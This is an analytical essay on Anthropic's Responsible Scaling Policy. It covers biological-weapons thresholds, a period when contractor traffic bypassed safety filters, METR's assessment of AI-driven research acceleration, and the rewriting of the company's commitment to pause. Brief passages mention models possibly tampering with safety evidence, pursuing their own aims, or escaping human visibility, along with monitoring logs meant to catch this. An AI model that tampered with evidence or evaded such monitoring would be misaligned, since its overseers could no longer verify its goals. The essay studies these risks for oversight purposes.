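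Mowshowitz expects Anthropic and other developers to change any threshold that a model crosses in a way that seems harmless, and to act cautiously if a model seems dangerous without crossing one. He thinks their recent release decisions have mostly been good, but he would like companies to honour a threshold even when they believe a crossing should not count.

The evidence about novel weapons is even thinner than the evidence about known ones, because nobody can run a realistic trial. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of a later model that Anthropic also placed below the threshold, notes that the finding depends heavily on labor-intensive evaluations. The newest automated test for this threshold that the reviewers knew of dated from May 2026.

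Estimates of the overall risk are correspondingly wide. In Mowshowitz's account of the August report, Anthropic put the chance that a given threat actor attempts such a weapon at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1% to 10%, and the chance that somebody then uses the weapon at 5% to 20% per decade. Multiplying these gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each actor. With ten such actors, the total would be between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50 per decade, which matches the range Mowshowitz quotes. The top of that range is 400 times the bottom, a problem the toy model of misuse also had.

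Mowshowitz also objects that the chance of success depends on how much AI helps, which is the question in dispute. He argues that 5% to 20% is too low for the chance of use, given the history of laboratory accidents and other unintended releases.

### Which threshold Anthropic treats as crossed

Anthropic now treats the threshold for known weapons as crossed and the one for novel weapons as not crossed. According to hugobowne, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model in early 2026, had probably crossed the first threshold because it could give specific, usable information that saved even experts substantial time. gentic.news reports that Anthropic then found that Mythos 5 met only the first threshold, but applied protections for both.

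The August report rated the risk from each kind of weapon as low, though with substantial uncertainty about novel ones, according to Webull. A model can cross the threshold and still have a low risk rating, because the threshold concerns what the model could do without safeguards, while the rating takes them into account. Once a model has crossed the threshold, its rating depends largely on whether the filters work.

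Those filters also restrict legitimate research. Anthropic says in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Claude Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 it sells to the public, can outperform experts on some very complex biological tasks. But requests that could serve either medicine or weapons go to a weaker model, so professional biologists and drug developers can't yet use Fable for much of their work. Anthropic is trying to open access to researchers it has vetted.

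### Eleven months without filters

In May 2025, Anthropic introduced filters for Opus 4 that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic also pays outside firms to supply people who help train its models by talking to them and rating their answers, and none of this traffic passed through the filters until April 2026. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had this unfiltered access and generated around 133 million exchanges.

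The cause was a setting intended for internal use. It turned off the filters and also stopped the system from recording conversations that the filters would have flagged, so no reviewer saw them. The outside firms vetted the workers, and many of these firms had no screening that would have stopped even the relatively unskilled attackers covered by the threshold for known weapons. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 such an attacker could probably have got a job at one of the firms.

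Anthropic then had another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, search everything the workers had written in that period. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from people Anthropic had asked to test the model with harmful requests. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the test conversations, and found no clear misuse, though a handful concerned topics with both peaceful and harmful uses.

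The company considers it very unlikely that the gap caused harm. As ai.rud.is explains, the company bases this partly on the fact that most of these conversations were short, whereas an attacker would need help repeatedly over weeks. Mowshowitz doubts that this holds in every case, since a group stuck on a single problem might need only one answer. The search is better evidence than the length of the conversations, but its reliability depends on how many harmful exchanges Sonnet 5 would miss.

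Version 2.2 had rules that should have prevented this. If Anthropic gave trusted users a model with weaker safeguards, it had to show that other controls, such as vetting users and monitoring what they did, provided equivalent protection. The workers had unfiltered access, but they were vetted unevenly and there was no record of flagged conversations. Anthropic had spent months deciding whether Opus 4 needed the stricter safeguards, but a wrongly applied setting left them off for one of the largest groups of people using its models.

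In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from known weapons as "very low" without considering the rating platforms. In August, it raised this to "low" because of the gap, and said the discovery made it more likely that there were "other, similar issues unknown to us".

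## Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research

The thresholds for weapons concern what outsiders could do with a model. Anthropic has a separate threshold for what its models do inside the company, where they write code, run experiments and help build their successors. If AI took over most of that work, each generation of models could speed up the development of the next, and models might gain dangerous abilities of every kind before anyone had safeguards ready. This is one reason Anthropic assesses AI research before other fields, such as energy or weapons development. It also thinks AI research suits its models' strengths and is easier to assess.

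In November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met this threshold. It had reported in a document dated one day earlier that its newest released model had not met it. The two statements are compatible because the threshold no longer depends only on what a single model can do.

### Five versions of the definition

| Version | Date | What counted as crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Automating entry-level research or dramatically accelerating progress, grouped together |
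| 2.1 | March 2025 | The same two abilities, as separate levels |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | For acceleration, compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | The same doubling, now clearly of AI capabilities and not of researchers' productivity |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Replacing all research staff at competitive cost, or doubling the pace of progress for reasons plausibly due to AI |

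Anthropic made the April change after readers noticed that version 3.0 was ambiguous. Compressing two years of progress into one could mean that AI models improve twice as fast or that researchers get twice as much done. Anthropic had meant the first and said the edit did not significantly change the policy.

Version 3.4 gives two ways to meet the threshold. One is for Anthropic's models to be able to replace all its research scientists and research engineers, at no more than five times the cost. The other has three conditions:

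- Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the rate at which its models' overall capabilities improve.
- It is plausible that the automation of research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

The baseline for the doubling is demanding. Progress has to be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and twice as fast as the best sustained progress the company has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. The condition on causes is much looser, since AI's role only has to be plausible. That seems a fair compromise, because a company can roughly measure its own pace but can't rerun the same year without AI to see how much slower it would have gone.

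The acceleration test also differs from the replacement test in that testers cannot run it on a single model. They can score a model on research tasks, but a rate of progress describes a whole series of models, including ones the company has not finished.

### Why doubling progress takes more than doubling productivity

A footnote in the policy gives an example. Suppose that in an ordinary year a developer's computing power and the efficiency of its methods each triple, for a combined 9-fold gain. Yearly gains multiply, so two such years give an 81-fold gain, and a developer that doubles its rate of progress makes that gain in one year. An 18-fold gain in one year would be only about 1.3 times the usual pace.

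AI that helps with research does not make chips arrive sooner. If computing power still grows threefold in a year, methods have to become 27 times as efficient that year to reach the 81-fold total, which is as much as they usually improve in three years. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives a similar figure, 2.5 to 3 times the usual rate. She then estimates how much more labour this would take, using a simple model in which finding better methods depends equally on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments. If computing power stays the same, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so tripling the rate takes nine times the labour.

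Her model gives these results for the example in Anthropic's policy:

| Researchers' productivity | Yearly gain from methods | Total yearly gain | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3-fold | 9-fold | 1.0 |
| 2 times | 4.7-fold | 14-fold | 1.2 |
| 4 times | 9-fold | 27-fold | 1.5 |
| 9 times | 27-fold | 81-fold | 2.0 |

On these assumptions, Anthropic would have met the threshold once its researchers became twice as productive under the reading of version 3.0 it rejected, whereas they have to become about nine times as productive under the reading it kept.

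Cotra raises her estimate to about ten times, because researchers who work faster also use up the easy ideas faster. She calls the figure very uncertain but notes that Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about twelve times. Their reports only weakly support her estimate, since METR's earlier research found it difficult to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

People may interpret a question differently even when its terms are precisely defined. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot study in which the organisers asked participants about a threefold acceleration of progress. The organisers had defined this as carefully as they could, but some participants' written reasoning suggested that they had understood it differently.

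### The evidence from February to August 2026

On 10 February 2026, under version 2.2 of the policy, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of the two research levels. It added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the policy, and the current version has no level for entry-level research. The separate misalignment threshold now covers much of what the lower level covered, because it also calls for an argument about the risk from models pursuing their own aims. Still, after finding it hard to show that its models were below the old level, Anthropic replaced a test based on the most junior researchers with one based on the entire research staff.

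In its first *Risk Report*, also from February, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR reviewed this section of the report and found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse answer options, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. METR also pointed out that the argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it.

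METR would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion if it had relied only on the report's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of public reports that the model had automated a key field. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's case also relied substantially on unpublished material, such as internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

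A faster pace alone does not meet the threshold, because the cause matters too. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic's explanation for the jump in ability that came with Claude Mythos Preview, which was that the gains it could identify were "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance". Another possible cause is reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that three of four measures of AI capability had sped up, and that reasoning models were improving roughly two to three times as fast as other models. If progress was faster in 2026 than in 2024, anyone applying the threshold has to work out how much of the difference came from reasoning models and how much from AI doing research.

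By August, Anthropic's models scored so high on its best research tests that the results were no longer informative, as ai.rud.is notes. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code Anthropic added to its production systems. In the public version of the August *Risk Report*, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but put the speedup at "less than a factor of 2".

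According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

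METR was right about this. The uncertainty in any such estimate is many times larger than the 0.03 between 1.97 and 2. Anthropic publicly compared its figure with the threshold but left out its own view that it might already have crossed it.

METR nevertheless agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. It thought those models might plausibly have crossed what it called Anthropic's "early warning threshold". According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not. The risk can be low even if the threshold has been crossed, since an early warning is useful only if it comes before the risk is high.

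### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR reviewed the August report as part of a larger investigation, which it published on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work. From 12 August to 29 October, METR had roughly two and a half full-time-equivalent staff at Anthropic. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyse the data.

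According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, but it did see performance data for those models, which outsiders normally don't. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) stresses that such access was unusual, since most information about the technology and its risks has come from the companies themselves.

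The published estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score had risen since October 2025 with how fast it had risen before then.

| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
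| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

METR suggested that the gap between 1.9 and 1.4 may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The estimate also depends on which Anthropic models are included. Adding recent internal models, which an outsider could not have done, raised it from about 1.7 to about 1.9. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI), Mowshowitz (2026) points out that someone who saw only the public models could argue that there had been one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace.

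Even the 1.9 figure uses a different baseline from the policy's. METR used March 2024 to October 2025, while Anthropic uses its fastest sustained progress without significant help from AI. If AI was already speeding up research in 2025, METR's baseline is too fast and 1.9 understates the acceleration. But 1.9 overstates it if Anthropic progressed unusually fast over three generations without such help.

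METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. Anthropic's rule requires only that AI plausibly account for a substantial part of a doubling, and 80% easily satisfies that. If the rule instead required AI to double the pace by itself, Anthropic would still be short of the threshold, because 80% of the extra 0.9 would mean AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one.

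The benchmarks are also mostly tasks with clear answers. A model can improve quickly at those without getting much better at choosing which experiment to run or noticing that a result makes no sense.

Readers cannot check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its main conclusions about risk. METR shared the conclusions themselves freely. The terms of the assessment allowed Anthropic to remove any non-public information, and allowed METR to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on what was missing. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

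Secrecy is easier to justify here than in most industries, because if Anthropic has found ways to make AI speed up research, publishing them could bring about the danger the threshold is meant to warn of. But the same details are commercially valuable, and outsiders can't tell how much was withheld for safety. The missing evidence might not have settled the matter anyway. METR reports that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure about it.

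### Turning the estimate into a probability

Suppose a board member asks how likely it is that progress has at least doubled. METR's interval does not answer this directly, but a simple illustration shows what it would take to get an answer. Assume that beliefs about the true ratio follow a lognormal distribution, which means that the logarithm of the ratio follows a bell curve. This is a natural choice for ratios because it treats doubling and halving as equally large changes. If 95% of the distribution lies between 1.5 and 2.8, its spread on the logarithmic scale is

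σ = (ln 2.8 − ln 1.5) / (2 × 1.96) ≈ 0.159

and the probability that the ratio is above 2 is

1 − Φ( (ln 2 − ln m) / σ )

where m is the centre of the distribution and Φ is the same function as in the formula for conditional power.

A lognormal curve with this spread can be centred on METR's best estimate of 1.9 or on the logarithmic midpoint of its interval, about 2.05, but not on both. The midpoint is higher because the interval extends proportionally further above the estimate than below it. The table also includes METR's estimate from all developers' models, with the same spread assumed.

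| Centre of the distribution | Probability that progress has more than doubled |
|---|---|
| 1.4, from all developers' models | About 1% |
| 1.9, METR's main estimate | About 37% |
| 2.05, the midpoint of the interval | About 56% |

Someone using the second row would conclude that progress has probably not doubled, while someone using the third would conclude that it probably has, even though both rely on the same study and differ only on a technicality about the shape of a curve. The first row suggests that the choice of which models to count matters far more than the statistical error described by the interval.

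Whether a figure such as 37% requires Anthropic to act depends on the standard of evidence. If the company has to act once a doubling is more likely than not, 37% is too low. If it has to act unless it can be 95% sure that progress has not doubled, 37% and 56% both require action. Version 2.2 of the policy was closer to the second standard, since Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show otherwise. Version 3.4 makes this threshold depend on whether Anthropic "determine[s]" that progress has doubled, but the definition does not specify how sure the company has to be.

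### Three filings and a system card

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public during the same weeks. On 26 October it submitted its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which describes a company's business and risks to investors. It submitted *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 2 November and a second amendment on 10 November. Zinner compared what the company wrote about acceleration in these three filings and in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model.

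| Date | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | Original filing | It might not notice a significant acceleration until after the fact |
| 2 November | First amendment | It had already failed to notice one in time, and it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 system card | This model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
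| 10 November | Second amendment | It had met the threshold |

In the last filing, Anthropic said the determination was "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It did not base the determination on what it had observed from current models. It also deleted a sentence from the earlier version saying it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

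The policy's wording allows this combination. In the system card, Anthropic assessed one model, which did not seem close to replacing the company's research staff. In the filing, it assessed the pace of progress across models, including ones it had not yet built. The policy counts a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it has observed, so a company could meet the threshold before releasing, or even finishing, any model that met it.

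Anthropic has a good reason for counting expectations. It told investors that much of its evidence "is derived from lagging indicators", which change only after the thing they measure has changed. In an invented example, the pace of research doubles on 1 January. The first model to benefit is ready at the end of April, two more follow at the ends of June and August, and analysts need all three to be sure that the trend is steeper. By the time they confirm the doubling at the end of August, the company has made progress that would have taken sixteen months at the old pace. If its safeguards take another six months to build, they will be ready fourteen months after the doubling.

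A forecast can remove that delay, much as Karnofsky's buffer was meant to do for biological weapons. But outsiders are even less able to check a forecast than a measurement. Anthropic's filing does not specify the future models, how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or when. METR saw forecasts of how future models would perform, but Anthropic's redactions prevented it from describing them.

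The timing of the determination is also hard to judge. The policy already counted expected progress in July. In August, Anthropic's private estimate was just below 2, and it thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. A company in that position might have expected to pass 2 soon, and so have met the threshold three months earlier. Anthropic may have had good grounds for expecting otherwise, but it has not published the forecasts that would show when or why its view changed. METR's assessment appeared between the two amendments, but the public record doesn't show whether it influenced the second.

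### What happened after Anthropic met the threshold

Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop anything, because the current policy no longer contains a promise to pause. Instead, the company has a list of safety projects:

- ambitious research on protecting its models from the world's best-resourced attackers
- complete logs of all critical AI development, which AI systems search for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models
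- systematic checks of its models' behaviour and aims
- internal testers who find more ways around its safeguards than all the outsiders in its bug-bounty programmes, which pay people to report such flaws
- published reports on all of this, with review by at least one outside expert

Some of this work was under way long before November, including the security projects, which Anthropic had started by April. The logs address the danger, described in Anthropic's filing, that as AI does more of the work, the company "may lose visibility" into processes that people may then find hard to understand and control.

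Anthropic recommends much more for the industry as a whole. At this threshold, a developer should be able to argue that neither insiders, including its chief executive, nor even state-backed attackers could use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. It should also show that its models have no dangerous goals, while allowing for the possibility that AI systems tampered with the evidence. Anthropic does not commit to meeting these recommendations on its own, so the determination did not require it to meet them. According to Zinner, the company was still "evaluating the implications" of its determination and planned further reports. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

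The policy has stricter rules on outside review for "highly capable" models, which it defines by this threshold. If Anthropic meets the threshold because of what it expects from future models, but its newest released model falls short, it is unclear whether those rules apply to any existing model.

Critics mainly object that Anthropic's response was too late and too limited. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, wrote four days before the second amendment that the threshold already appeared to have been crossed. She is more worried about what comes next. If faster research produces better models, which speed up research further, she thinks a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which supports part of her argument. But her extrapolation assumes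 the trend compounds, and a single year's estimate that could plausibly be 1.3 or 3 is a weak basis for projecting another year.

Mowshowitz was less surprised by METR's findings than by other people's surprise, since staff at the AI companies had been warning of faster progress for some time. He praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation, regretted how much was redacted and suggested that Congress obtain the full report. He had earlier complained that Anthropic conceded versions of his objections in the August report without changing its conclusions.

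Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the acceleration that this threshold is meant to detect, whereas it has no wish to sell help with biological weapons. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company's central business plan is to have AI improve AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. Mowshowitz also writes that Anthropic will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does too. On 12 September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. METR's team was at Anthropic at the time, measuring how much the pace of improvement had increased.

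## The commitment to pause, and how it was rewritten

Anthropic could meet its threshold for automated research in November 2026 and keep working because in February it had dropped its promise to pause. That promise had been the best-known part of its first Responsible Scaling Policy, and many people outside the company had thought it was binding.

### The promise of 2023

In September 2023 Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling" of its models, or delay releasing them, whenever it could build stronger models faster than it could put the matching protections in place. Scaling covered any broad gain in capability, whether from more computing power or better methods. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, Anthropic called the commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of its policy and said it was adopting the policy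 unilaterally.

Under the policy, if a test suggested that a model was close to the next safety level and the protections for that level weren't ready, Anthropic would stop training and check whether the test had been too cautious. If it had, the company would write new tests, update the policy and resume. If the model really was close, training would stay stopped until the protections were in place. If the model had already passed the level, staff would lock down its weights and senior managers would decide whether to delete them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to stop.

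Anthropic kept the right to revise all of this. Its board would approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company would publish them before they took effect. It expected most changes to be small, such as a new safety level or a different set of tests. It compared its position to "building the airplane while flying it", and it had defined only the current safety level and the next one.

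Anthropic's clauses on competitors were strict at first. It would not treat a danger as acceptable merely because other companies' models already posed it. It could imagine substantially loosening its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with governments, for instance if a rogue state was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. According to GovAI, version 2 of the policy widened this exception. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. It would then also press the US government to regulate. The wider exception was in a footnote, and many people went on treating the commitment to pause as unconditional.

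In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, Anthropic still committed to pause training any model as capable as one that needed the stricter ASL-3 security, until that security was in place. It also said it would withdraw a model or delete its weights if less drastic measures were not enough. Anthropic never had to act on these commitments, as the safeguards for Claude Opus 4 were ready when it released the model that month.

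### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. It separated what Anthropic would do regardless of other companies from what it recommended for the whole industry but would not promise to do alone. Under version 2.2, for example, a model that could dramatically accelerate AI development would have required protection against theft by state-level attackers. Version 3.0 only recommends that protection, and Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious research projects on security at the same threshold.

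Anthropic also began publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports. The Roadmap lists goals that are "not hard commitments", and Anthropic publicly grades itself on them. The company said it would try not to weaken a goal simply because it was failing to reach it. Risk Reports are due every three to six months and normally need only executives' approval. If Anthropic proceeds largely because rivals' models pose similar risks anyway, the board and the Trust must also approve the report.

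The remaining part of the promise to pause went into an appendix on competitors. It applies mainly to "highly capable" models, a term that since July 2026 has meant models that cross the threshold for automated research.

| What Anthropic must have evidence of | What it promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
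| Every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can argue strongly that the risk is contained | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and to delay if necessary |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The first two rows can require a delay, but only if Anthropic has "clear" or "strong" evidence about its rivals. Companies keep their unreleased models and much of their security secret, so such evidence will be rare. Neither row applies in the most likely situation, where several developers are close together and at least one has weak or unknown safeguards. Version 2.2 had resolved doubt about a model in favour of caution, but under the appendix, doubt about competitors means Anthropic has no duty to delay.

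Anthropic has since softened this a little. In version 3.1, from April 2026, it added that it might consider pausing in other cases, and in the current version it "would strongly consider pausing". That wording makes a pause more likely, but nobody could use it to show that Anthropic failed to pause when it should have.

### The defence of the change

Anthropic's main argument is that a pause by one company could make the world less safe. If the others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models.

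Suppose, for illustration, that a careful developer's models add a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe and a careless rival's add 3%, for a total of about 4%. If the careful developer pauses and the rival carries on as before, the total falls to 3%. The pause increases the total risk, as this argument claims, only if it makes the rival's models more than a third riskier, perhaps because the rival no longer has a competitor's safety standards to match.

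There is some evidence of such influence. Anthropic notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy, and that some companies later added filters against biological weapons. But a company can publish a policy for others to copy without having the most advanced models. Anthropic's chief executive concedes that the company's example would still have some effect if it were behind, though a weaker one (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). The argument is also much stronger against a pause of several years than one of several weeks.

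Anthropic's second argument is that one company cannot build some of the later safeguards on its own. It cites the research organisation RAND, which judged that the highest of its five levels of security for model weights was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, doubted that Anthropic could protect its models from state-backed thieves within about two years unless it paused, potentially for years, or prioritised security so heavily that development slowed just as much. The company could have defined its unfinished safety levels to be easy to meet, but it said this would defeat their purpose.

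Karnofsky adds that people work harder towards a demanding target when they can reach it. He credits the old policy with making Anthropic's filters much harder to get around, a goal that turned out to be achievable. The requirements for later levels were not achievable, and he thinks they distorted the company's planning and risk assessments.

The new goals have had at least one success. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding as many ways around its filters for chemical and biological weapons as all the outsiders in its bug-bounty programme combined. It had only "moderate confidence" that it could do this by 1 January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it finished on 6 October. Voluntary goals can evidently get useful work done, but this one never required Anthropic to hold back a model, and the old promise was meant for cases where safety work was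 not finished in time.

### The complaint that the promise was never binding

Many critics were angrier about the broken promise than about the new policy. One says that Anthropic employees told them more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, as Ulysses had himself tied so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. Others say that people chose careers partly because of the promise. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specific examples of this, and that he had always expected a new kind of policy to change dramatically. He never thought unilateral commitments to pause were a good idea, but he regrets that the first policy gave such a strong impression of making one.

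The critics can cite Anthropic's public statements as well as private conversations. Anthropic drew attention to the commitment in 2023, and it began version 2.2 by calling the policy a "public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate protection. Under an exception in a footnote, a reckless competitor could release Anthropic from its promise, but Anthropic did not invoke it. Anthropic removed the promise even though it acknowledged that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen."

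The timing also supports the critics. In February, Anthropic removed the requirement for state-level security at the threshold for dramatic acceleration, and in November it determined that it had met the rewritten threshold. If version 2.2 had still been in force, the company might soon have had to choose between that security and its next model. Anthropic's defenders can reply that this is why it was right to change an impossible requirement early and openly.

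Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund weighed both sides of the change in their analysis for GovAI. They disliked it at first, mainly because it made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. A company that has promised to pause attracts scrutiny if it breaks the promise and sends a credible signal of danger if it keeps it. They did not expect a report that admits high risk and then justifies deployment to have the same effect. They also pointed out that the old policy began with strong safeguards that Anthropic could lower if its rivals were lax, while the new one begins with weaker safeguards that it will raise if its rivals are careful or far behind.

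They nevertheless came to see the change more favourably. They thought Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it and explained why. Using the exception would have tempted the company to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They preferred dropping the promise openly, since they had never thought a pause likely, and they valued the new reports. They still wanted firmer unilateral promises, such as a minimum number of staff for the Roadmap's goals or board approval for models above a certain capability.

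They are right that an honest statement of intent is better than a promise the company won't keep, but it is a poor substitute for one it would have kept. Whether Anthropic could have made such a promise depends on what the consequences of breaking it would have been.

### Time inconsistency

Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if it is the best one to announce but no longer the best one to carry out when the time comes. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, who made the idea famous in 1977, gave the example of houses on a flood plain. A government would like to announce that it will never build flood defences there, so that nobody moves in. But if people do move in, the government will want to protect them, and builders who foresee this ignore the announcement.

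A promise to pause has the same structure. Suppose, using invented figures, that the promise is worth $5 billion to a company if people believe it, because it attracts staff and customers. There is a 20% chance that the company will later reach a threshold without the necessary safeguards. Pausing would then cost it $20 billion, and it values avoiding the danger at $8 billion, so it would be $12 billion worse off if it paused.

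| What happens | Expected value to the company |
|---|---|
| The company makes no promise | 0 |
| People believe the promise and the company keeps it | $2.6 billion |
| People believe the promise and the company breaks it without penalty | $5 billion |
| Nobody believes the promise and the company would break it | 0 |

The company does better by making and keeping the promise than by making none. But once it reaches the threshold, it already has the $5 billion and can only lose by pausing. It will keep the promise only if breaking it would cost more than $12 billion. Anyone who foresees this will not believe the promise, so the company loses the benefit of making it.

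The penalty for breaking a voluntary policy is mostly damage to the company's reputation, and a right to revise the policy reduces that damage. A company would probably lose more trust by releasing a model in open breach of its own rule than by changing the rule months earlier and publishing an explanation. It can therefore limit the damage by revising the rule before the rule becomes hard to keep.

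A company that revises a commitment may be evading it, or may have learned that its original plan was wrong. One way to judge is to ask which of its reasons were new. Anthropic says that governments acted more slowly than it had hoped and that its test results were more ambiguous than it had expected, and it could not have been sure of either in 2023. But competition was already a known problem, because METR had proposed an escape clause for it in the month that Anthropic published its first policy. Anthropic chose a much narrower clause.

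### The LeCun test

Samuel Bowman, a safety researcher at Anthropic, suggested in 2024 that a scaling policy should pass what he called the LeCun test, named after Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who doubts that advanced AI threatens humanity. If another company adopted the policy and put someone with such doubts in charge of carrying it out, the policy should still make the company behave safely, or at least make any failure obvious to outsiders. The test is useful because it assesses only what the policy requires, without relying on the goodwill of the people who apply it.

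The finished parts of the first policy would have been fairly hard for a sceptic to ignore. One rule required training to stop if a model passed half of a listed set of tasks and the security measures were missing. But a sceptic could have called the tests overly conservative and written new ones, or asked the board to change the policy.

Version 3.0 does worse on the most important point, because a sceptical chief executive could find the argument for safety strong, judge that the benefits exceed the risks and proceed without breaking any rule. Karnofsky acknowledges that a policy flexible enough to let a company do the right thing also lets it do nothing. The executive would still have to keep the existing filters against biological weapons and publish a Risk Report every few months. Under the current version, at least 200 employees would also see the complete report. These provisions would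 make a careless decision easier to notice, which meets part of Bowman's standard, but nobody who noticed it would have the power to stop it.

### Competitor clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Other developers have also made their safeguards depend on what their rivals do. OpenAI said in its revised Preparedness Framework of April 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind wrote in its 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures it described might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

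| Policy | What allows weaker safeguards | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | A reckless actor is about to cause a global catastrophe | Consult governments and make the case in public as far as possible |
| Anthropic, version 2 | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Press the US government for regulation |
| OpenAI, 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, avoid a meaningful rise in overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival |
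| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Other organisations do not adopt similar measures | None stated in the clause |
| Anthropic, version 3.0 | Nothing needs to happen, because the stronger safeguards are only recommendations | Explain the reasoning in a Risk Report |

OpenAI's clause is the best drafted of these. It applies only after a rival has released something, which outsiders can check, whereas a company can always suspect that a rival is "about to" pass a threshold. OpenAI must also announce the adjustment. But OpenAI decides whether it has met the conditions, and the condition on overall risk has the same weakness as any marginal comparison, which is that if each company may lower its safeguards to just above those of the least careful competitor, safeguards across the industry can fall a long way without anyone breaking a rule.

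### What exactly stops

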